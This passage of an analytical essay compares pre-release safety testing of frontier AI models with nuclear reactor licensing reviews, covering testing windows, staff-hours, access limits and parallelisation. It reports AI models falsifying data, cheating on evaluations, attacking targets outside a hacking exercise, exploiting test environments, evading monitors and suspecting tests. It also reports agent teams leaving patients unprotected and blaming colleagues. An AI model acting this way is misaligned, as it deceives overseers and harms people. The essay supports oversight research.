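| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
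| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The table does not cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. It also omits tests whose length nobody disclosed, so the testing times it lists may not be typical. For the models before GPT-6 Astra, miclchen lists testing time but not staff-hours.

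Some testing periods included weekends, so they had fewer working days than calendar days. AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, so its eight days included six working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran over Easter and included at most six working days.

None of the review periods reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, though GPT-5's came closest. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and released the model on 7 August, so METR had access for exactly 20 business days if it kept it until the day before the release. But METR evaluated the model over three weeks and had preliminary results by 1 August.

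Review windows haven't shortened steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, a week with GPT-4.5 and then three weeks with GPT-5. AISI had six working days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, while CAISI had a week with each. Evaluators also run different tests, so three days for one may not be comparable with three days for another.

### Tests that evaluators could not finish

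Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is the clearest case of a review window being too short for the work. It received one checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint, and it has indicated that it had less testing time than the dates suggest. Publishing no assessment was more useful to readers than a weak one, because nobody could mistake it for a pass. But the decision didn't delay the release by long, if at all.

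Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra, and for two of them it could send requests at a high rate and read the model's reasoning. Apollo reported that in one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do.

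Apollo managed 30,000 runs of a single task in three days. The rate fell from 36% to 0.17%, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given the short window and Astra's awareness of possible testing. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote in 41% and 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

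AISI also ran out of time with Astra. It built a new test, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake, and found that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. A short review can therefore find serious problems, but AISI did not finish testing whether Astra, working as an agent, could evade the systems that monitor it. AISI said that the limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

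OpenAI tested monitor evasion itself and found that Astra could sometimes escape detection when told to try. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unwelcome result, but readers still have to rely mainly on the developer for evidence about monitor evasion.

Three working days is short compared with AISI's original plans. In 2024, AISI allowed one to two weeks for a few days of automated tests, plus quality checks and reporting. Manual work, the first stage meant to support "meaningful conclusions", would then take another one to two weeks. At that pace, AISI could have run automated tests on Opus 4.6 in three days but not finished checking them. It may have become faster since then, and it could do some of the analysis after its access ended.

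An outside reviewer sometimes gets no time with a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving the previous version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Anthropic did let at least one other outsider test the new model, since it reports that a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files the model should not have been able to reach.

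Evaluators can keep testing a model after its release, but the system they test then may be different. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, several independent testers could not evaluate it fully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Access before release can avoid the refusals and rerouting if the developer supplies a version without safeguards.

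### Staff, usage caps and costs

Some testers say they now get days with a model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They also complain that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and that the developer caps the number of requests. They quickly reach the cap and can't run large evaluations before the release. A three-day window may therefore include many hours of waiting.

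The tests are becoming more expensive. Longer tasks use more computing, and the most realistic hacking tests need unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, a test set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it, and it would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

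Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes both the short windows and the limited access to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Evaluators can also depend on the companies for computing. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units used to meter model use, for evaluations and other work. An NRC applicant also pays for its own review, but the NRC sets the hourly rate and decides how many hours the review needs.

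The few staffing figures vary widely. The largest in miclchen's compilation is for Microsoft's red team, which used more than 70 experts over several weeks to test GPT-5. This was not an independent review, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. By contrast, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks (about 120 hours, at eight hours a day) attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The direct access Anthropic gave this person to the systems probably mattered more than the number of hours.

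### Access to reasoning and internal documents

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is unusual because it describes METR's access in detail but does not say how long the review lasted, how many people worked on it or how many hours they spent. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model had misbehaved.

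METR had far better access than a customer has, but its main measurement still failed. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

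The result then depended on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable. It instead concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on the general trend in AI and partly on other test scores provided by OpenAI, the model's developer.

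As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also argues that traditional pre-release tests cannot establish whether models are merely learning to hide misbehaviour better, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

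### Reviews that are not tied to a launch

Some of METR's longer projects get closer to those systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 took about 18 weeks, six times as long as METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and covered AI companies' use of agents instead of a single release. The companies supplied information about how they used AI agents internally, and METR added six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure (METR, 2026). Evaluators without a release deadline can choose work of this kind, but the 18-week duration doesn't show how many people did it.

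METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. These reports are the closest thing to a safety case in frontier AI, and METR's access to the evidence behind them has varied a good deal. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and other internal material, received written answers and interviewed staff. For its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

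METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still disagreed with it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

Documents can matter a lot even when reviewers run no tests. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would have viewed the monitoring too favourably, however long they spent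 on it.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so they may not agree that the risk is low for more capable models.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, according to a Japanese news article (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

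Three weeks later METR published two assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check everything the reviewers learned. NRC staff also see trade secrets that the public doesn't, but the NRC is a public authority that can refuse a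 licence.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal things the company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and had found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had overlooked. It contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, the month before that model's release. Anthropic took about seven months to find this incident, so AISI could hardly have found it in its three working days with the model.

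### What matching a reactor review would take

The 115,000 staff-hours that the NRC spent on the first phase of its original NuScale review give a sense of scale. A person working eight hours a day supplies 160 hours in 20 business days, so fitting the same effort into that time would take

115,000 hours ÷ 160 hours each ≈ 719 people.

This assumes that nobody goes on leave, attends training or does other work. At the NRC's figure of 1,420 technical hours per person a year, it would take about 1,050 people. Matching the whole NuScale review, at about 257,000 hours, would take more than 1,600 people even at eight hours a day.

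A more realistic AI evaluation might have ten people for three weeks:

10 people × 15 days × 8 hours = 1,200 hours.

That is about 1% of the NuScale figure and less than the 1,500 hours that the NRC planned for the Hermes hearing alone. Ten people is a guess, and probably a high one for some evaluators. Over AISI's three working days on Opus 4.6, ten people would have worked only 240 hours.

A larger staff would narrow the gap but not close it. If AISI or CAISI assigned 100 evaluators to one model for 20 business days, the evaluators would work 16,000 hours, about 14% of the hours spent on NuScale's first phase. An institute that tests several developers' models could rarely assign that many people to one model.

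Total review hours also depend on the number of outside groups. OpenAI used AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, the security company Irregular and private red-teaming organisations to test GPT-6 Astra. But even eight teams of ten people, working 40 hours a week for three weeks, would supply only 9,600 hours.

The NuScale review is a demanding benchmark, partly because the company kept changing its design. The ten evaluators' 1,200 hours are about 4% of the 27,000 hours that the NRC planned for the Kemmerer construction permit. Matching Kemmerer's planned hours in 20 business days would take 169 people, which is a large team but a more realistic one than matching NuScale would require.

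### What the staff-hours miss

AI developers do a great deal of testing themselves. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for more than eight days. This excludes the computing used by the AI models that made the attacks. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra to see how often the model overstepped its instructions. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

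Developers' reviews can also involve substantial human effort. Puresource News reports that participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, nearly as many hours as ten evaluators would work in three weeks. They found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request.

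All this work makes the models safer, but adding it to the AI total would make the comparison unfair, because the NRC's total excludes the far larger number of hours that NuScale spent on its application. A better comparison is with the findings that the FAA delegates to Boeing, although the FAA still issues the certificate itself. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, on the recommendation of an internal safety group.

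Work done for earlier reviews is a stronger reason to think that 1,200 hours understates the effort. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it had already measured the time horizons of Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5. AISI tested Astra partly with evaluations it had used before, and the private red-teaming organisations knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from previous launches. The work of building those tests and learning those systems took place before the evaluation window. NRC staff similarly benefited from having reviewed the AP600 when they reviewed the AP1000.

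Earlier work helps more when the new model is similar to the old one. AISI measured how hard a maths problem GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra could each solve without writing out any reasoning. Sol managed problems that take a person about 4 minutes, and Astra managed ones that take about 31. Monitors often rely on reading a model's reasoning, so an evaluator who assumed that Astra would be as easy to monitor as Sol would have been wrong, even though METR had published its evaluation of Sol only ten weeks before Astra's release.

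## Whether more reviewers and more computing can replace years

Outside evaluators usually have small teams and limited access to a model, but a government or a developer could give them far more staff and access. Extra resources should shorten an AI review more than a reactor or aircraft review, because anyone who holds a model's files can copy it exactly and test all the copies at once.

Boeing would have needed 37 identical aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, to complete the 737-10's 2,060 test hours in a week. But an evaluator can complete 2,060 hours of testing in a week by running 13 copies of a model day and night. Apollo ran one task 30,000 times on GPT-6 Astra in three days. A single copy would have needed about seven months if each run took ten minutes.

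Repetition on this scale can reveal rare failures. If a failure never appears in n independent runs, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 of its runs, so the true rate under those instructions is probably below 1.5 in 10,000. An aircraft maker could not get the same assurance by flying a dangerous manoeuvre 20,000 times.

An institute can multiply its reviewers in the same way if some of them are AI agents.

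### The work that extra staff cannot shorten

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. His argument, now called Amdahl's law, applies equally to a review:

T = S + P/N

Here T is the review's calendar duration, S is the time its serial work takes, P is the time the original team needs for the parallel work, and N is how many times larger the team becomes. Suppose that 12 months of a 42-month review are serial:

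| Team | Serial work (months) | Parallel work (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 times larger | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 times larger | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 times larger | 12 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| Unlimited | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Doubling the team saves 15 months, but going from 10 times the original staff to 100 times saves less than three months. To finish this review in one month, or about 20 business days, an agency would have to cut the serial work to less than a month, however many people it hired.

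The 12 months are only an illustration. An agency can sometimes reduce S by reorganising, as the NRC did for Kemmerer when it ran the final stages in parallel. But some steps have a fixed order, because nobody can retest a fix before the applicant has made it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Software provides the best evidence that AI can compress years of expert checking. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, and until recently only specialists could do it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the central part of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof by 2009, or about half a day's work per line of code. He estimates that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

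In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic turned 239 of the tests into mathematical statements that the test program would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them step by step. Claude also patched the bugs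 it found along the way.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, but nobody has to read the proofs. If Rocq accepts a proof, a reviewer needs to trust only Rocq and the statement it checked, however reliable Claude is.

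The comparison with seL4 makes the saving look larger than it is, because the seL4 proof established much more, showing that the code does what its specification requires. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, has since completed proofs for another type of processor, including a proof that seL4 stops an application from learning information without authorisation. Claude proved a weaker property, which an image library could satisfy while returning the wrong picture every time. Claude's proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time. OpenNET describes one result that is closer to seL4's, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard.

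Anthropic's staff time also counts. Its post lists 15 authors, and if all of them had worked full time for four weeks, the project would have taken a little over one person-year. That is still a small fraction of 20 person-years, and the project covered 123 libraries instead of one kernel.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports an even larger saving on another project, a 350-fold speedup over manual verification in translating programs and proofs from Rocq into Lean, a similar language. People defined a correct translation once, and the computer could then check any number of translations against that definition.

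Claude has also sped up mathematical work. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years. In August 2026, Claude completed a Lean proof in 11 days, building partly on Buzzard's project. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, reports that this required proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

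The early attempts failed because individual agents made progress but lost track of the whole. The agents succeeded after they began using Prove2Me, a platform with a shared tree of mathematical statements that records which ones depend on which. Once someone has written down all the statements, an agent can prove one theorem while assuming another that nobody has proved yet. Much of the serial work can then be done in parallel, although someone still has to get the tree right. Anthropic reports that the tree was rearranged on the seventh day and that all the theorems used were rechecked at the end.

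A safety case is also a tree of claims, but a computer can't check most of them in this way. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this expertise, but others have run into the same problem. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs run on. The proof was about zlib, so it did not rule out an error in the runtime.

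For a frontier AI model, the gap is much wider. Reviewers could ask for proofs about the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that confines it during a hacking test. But they have no mathematical definition of safe behavior for the model itself, so they have nothing for Rocq to check.

### AI in reactor reviews

The NRC has begun using AI on reactor applications, mostly to find and compare documents. It delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025, and its plans for 2026 included using AI in acceptance reviews and trying out AI agents.

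Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how NRC staff use SimplifAI when a plant owner asks to raise a reactor's output. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas divided among 17 NRC branches, and the agency wants to finish it in less than 12 months. Project managers use the tool to summarise an application and check that it contains what the rules require. The NRC is developing a second version for engineers, which compares an application with earlier ones and with questions the staff have asked before.

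These tasks are easy to divide because a mistake in one comparison doesn't affect the next. Project managers also use SimplifAI to sort the sections of an application into three groups by level of scrutiny. This is riskier because if the tool misplaced an important section, the NRC could give it too little attention, as the FAA did with MCAS. Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief, says that a person must always stay involved and that the tool supports professional judgement without replacing it.

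There are few measurements of how much review time AI saves. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reports the view of Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer. But the NRC was shortening its reviews in other ways over the same period, so a shorter review doesn't show how much time AI saved. Nakanishi gives no figures for time saved. A fair test would assign similar applications at random to teams with and without the AI tool, then compare the hours each team spent and the faults it found.

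Larger figures come from projections. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, describes a system that would cut nuclear regulatory review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%, but adds that industry and government would first have to commit to adopting it. Nuclear Engineering International cites a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, a Department of Energy programme, suggesting that reviews could be up to 50% shorter.

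Amdahl's law gives a way to check such claims. Cutting 65% from a 42-month review would leave 14.7 months. If 12 of the original months were serial work, the other 30 would have to shrink to 2.7, a speedup of about 11 times. AI might speed up document searches that much, but a similar speedup would be surprising for experiments or discussions with the applicant.

The most concrete time saving is in writing an application. The US Department of Energy reports that an AI tool produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The tool had considerable help from its sources, which included safety analyses that experts had already written, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*. The department plans to have AI write drafts and experts refine and review them. That could save applicants time but give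 the regulator more to read, unless the tool also makes applications more complete.

### Adding people

Regulators could also hire more people, as software companies have often done when projects ran late. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is known as Brooks's law.

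Brooks argued that the people who know a project best must stop their own work to train newcomers. Someone also has to divide the work again, and a larger team spends more time communicating, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, while the 719 needed to fit the first phase of the NuScale review into 20 business days would form about 258,000. Most of these pairs would never need to talk if managers divided the work sensibly, but an engineer might not know which of the other 718 people had seen a related problem.

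One can add this cost to Amdahl's formula:

T = S + P/N + c(N − 1)

The last term is the time lost to coordination, and c is the number of months added by each additional team's worth of people. In the 42-month example, suppose that c is 0.3 months. The review then takes 19.2 months with a team five times the original size, 17.7 months with one ten times the size, and 19.2 months again with one twenty times the size. Beyond a certain size, hiring more people makes the review longer.

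Later research supports a weaker version of Brooks's law. In *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) found in a computer simulation based on a NASA project that adding people late always raised the cost but did not always delay completion. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 open-source software projects and found that larger teams produced less per person. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) had found that larger open-source teams produced more per person, so the effect probably depends on how one measures output and how easily the work divides.

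Brooks was also writing about projects that were already late. A regulator that plans a large review from the start can train people before the application arrives, as the NRC can when it keeps a team together from one design to the next. AI agents need even less training, because an institute can give every copy the same files and instructions, but they still have to coordinate, as the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

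The more immediate problem with adding human reviewers is finding enough of them. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, calls on the NRC to better assess its workforce needs because the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. The NRC has been losing staff faster than it hires them. Making one review team ten times larger would therefore take experienced engineers from other reviews and slow those reviews down.

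### Agents that leave safety to each other

AI agents could relieve this shortage, but a team of agents may check less carefully than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, in which one agent acted as project manager and divided the job among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

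In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

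They could not do both. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 people, so even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams tended to choose less safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

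To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and quote evidence of what each agent did. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. Even when an agent noticed the problem, it was less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the problem was a colleague's responsibility, and others argued that it did not need fixing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s.

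Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomized only the team structures, not how the agents behaved.

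Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, did help. Teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, and 32 more if the project manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone to follow.

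Results were weaker on a second job, in which the agents built a news article recommender and had to trade views against misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A lead and a written specification together improved it by 8.5 points, while using a single agent improved it by 12.4.

These agents built software, and the experiments covered only Claude models, so the numbers may not apply to teams reviewing a safety case. But the NRC's human reviewers had a similar problem in the first NuScale certification, when each branch concentrated on its own part. If an institute divides a safety case among 100 agents, it should at least give one reviewer the job of testing the whole argument and the authority to reopen any part of it.

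### Blind spots that copies share

Even if every agent does its job, 100 copies of a model provide much less protection than 100 different reviewers. Suppose that a reviewer misses 10% of faults. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss a particular fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Copies of one model learned from the same data and may all fail to recognise the same kind of fault. The chance that N copies all miss a fault is then

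b + (1 − b)qᴺ

where b is the share of faults that none of them can recognise, and q is the chance that one copy misses any other fault. If half of the 10% are faults that no copy can recognise, b is 5%, and a thousand copies will still miss at least 5% of faults. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with one part that shrinks as N grows and another that stays the same.

The value of b for current models is unknown, but the verification project shows that repeating one method can leave faults undiscovered. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing is about as parallel as testing can be, and more of it would eventually have found some of these bugs, but trying to prove that the code had no bugs exposed them sooner. In the zlib case, however, fuzzing exposed an error that the proof did not cover. An institute with a fixed budget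 should therefore probably spend some of it on different methods, and on models from different developers, before buying more copies of the same reviewer.

Some faults also produce no signal that an automated test can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that runs without crashing but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. To find such a bug, a reviewer has to work out the rule. Anthropic tried four ways of doing this with AI models, and the simplest worked best. AI reviewers can evidently look for more than crashes, but they need some idea of what the software is for.

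AI safety tests have the same weakness, because they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a safer task to stand in for each one, and try to get the model to do that task. If the model can't, they infer that it probably can't do the dangerous thing either.

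That inference assumes that the list includes every important danger, that any dangerous model could do the substitute task, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can imagine what criminals would try. They think the assumptions are much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, which might find a method that no person has thought of or deliberately perform badly on the test.

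Using more computing only to repeat the same tests doesn't make any of the three assumptions more likely to be true. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs are good evidence about one task under one set of instructions, but almost none about what Astra would do with apparently open internet access. Once someone thought to build that situation, 499 runs were enough for AISI to find a serious problem, which was that Astra would attack outside targets.

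AI agents could help lengthen the list by proposing dangers and building tests for them. People would still have to decide which proposals were plausible, and agents based on the model under review might overlook the same attack methods that the model would hide.

### Which review tasks divide well

A task divides well if someone can define each piece in advance and check the result without knowing how the other pieces turned out. Test runs divide well, as do most document checks, such as confirming that a number in one chapter matches its source in another. Proofs divide best because a computer can check every piece. For these tasks, more staff and computing can plausibly turn years of work into weeks.

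Reviewers can't divide up the job of judging the whole safety case this way, because the importance of one part depends on the others, as NRC staff found with NuScale's electric power system. At least one person, or a small group in constant contact, has to understand enough of the case to notice when two parts that are acceptable on their own don't fit together.

At five minutes a page and eight hours a day, one person would need about six months of working days just to read NuScale's 12,000-page application, and adding reviewers would not shorten that. An AI model could read it much faster, and one agent with the whole application might notice more than a team whose members each read one chapter. A regulator could test this on old applications whose faults are now known before relying on the model's judgement.

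A 300-page safety case for a frontier AI model would take one person about 25 hours to read at 12 pages an hour. Even if thinking about it took several times as long, one expert could judge the whole argument within 20 business days, provided the evidence was ready and the model did not change in the meantime.

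## Whether rounds of questions, fixes and retests set a minimum time

Reviewers' questions often lead the applicant to change the product under review. The reviewers must then check the change, which may raise new questions. No step in a round can start until the one before it is finished, so rounds are the most likely source of the serial work that, under Amdahl's law, extra staff cannot shorten.

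### Waiting for answers about reactors

When NRC staff planned NuScale's first review, they proposed that the company answer each request for additional information (RAI) within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 days to give high-quality answers. According to the staff's account of lessons learned, the company met the 60-day goal about 70% of the time for questions on the application and 80% for questions on its topical reports.

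Suppose that the applicant takes 60 days to answer a question and the staff take 30 to assess the answer. If settling an issue takes four rounds, the total is

4 × (60 + 30) = 360 days.

Hiring more reviewers can shorten only the 30 days the staff take to assess each answer. If a team ten times larger could assess each answer in 3 days, the four rounds would still take 252 days. Even if the staff assessed every answer instantly, they would spend 240 days waiting for the applicant.

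Both figures in the sum are probably too low for difficult issues. Many of NuScale's late answers concerned the review's 29 hardest issues. If each answer has a 70% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 30 days for assessment is also optimistic, because it is the limit the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to adopt after complaining that applicants often waited months to learn whether an answer was good enough. More staff could presumably have shortened the assessment.

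An issue that takes four rounds does not necessarily delay the whole review, because staff and applicant can work on many issues at once. The minimum time depends on the longest series of rounds that must happen one after another. NuScale's late answers kept the staff from fully completing the second phase for some key chapters, including those on how the reactor would behave in an accident. But the review still finished in the planned 42 months, long enough for about 14 consecutive 90-day rounds.

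A chain can also run through several chapters. The staff could not review NuScale's chapter on electric power effectively until they had finished several others, including the accident analysis. If the accident analysis took three rounds and the electric power chapter then took one, the chain would be four rounds long.

Tests during the review can lengthen a chain in the same way. NuScale's emergency cooling valves included a part meant to stop them from opening at the wrong time. This part was not in the design NuScale described in its first talks with the staff, and NuScale had no test results for it when it applied in December 2016. The later test results led NuScale to make numerous changes to the valve system and do more analysis, all of which the staff then had to review. Extra reviewers could not have checked the final valve in 2016, because NuScale did not yet know that the valve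 would need to be redesigned. NuScale might have found this out sooner with more engineers.

Managers can end a long exchange without more evidence if the dispute is about what the rules require, but they cannot decide how a valve will behave. NuScale and the staff also disagreed about whether the safety analysis had to assume that this part of the valve could fail, and they settled the matter by taking it to the agency's senior leaders.

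### Rounds that undo earlier work

The 360-day sum depends on each round bringing an issue closer to settlement. That did not always happen in the review of AREVA's EPR. NRC staff say that AREVA's answers were often late or inadequate, so they had to keep asking about the same issues. AREVA also repeatedly revised its application. A revision made to answer one question could affect sections that the staff had already reviewed, so they had to review those sections again and ask more questions. Over five years the staff sent AREVA six revised schedules, eventually moving the date for the final safety report to June 2015.

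The staff tried to reduce the number of rounds by letting AREVA submit a draft answer and get comments before sending the final one. This made more work for the staff and did not seem to settle the technical issues more efficiently. Commenting on a draft is itself a round, so the new procedure may have added short rounds to the long ones.

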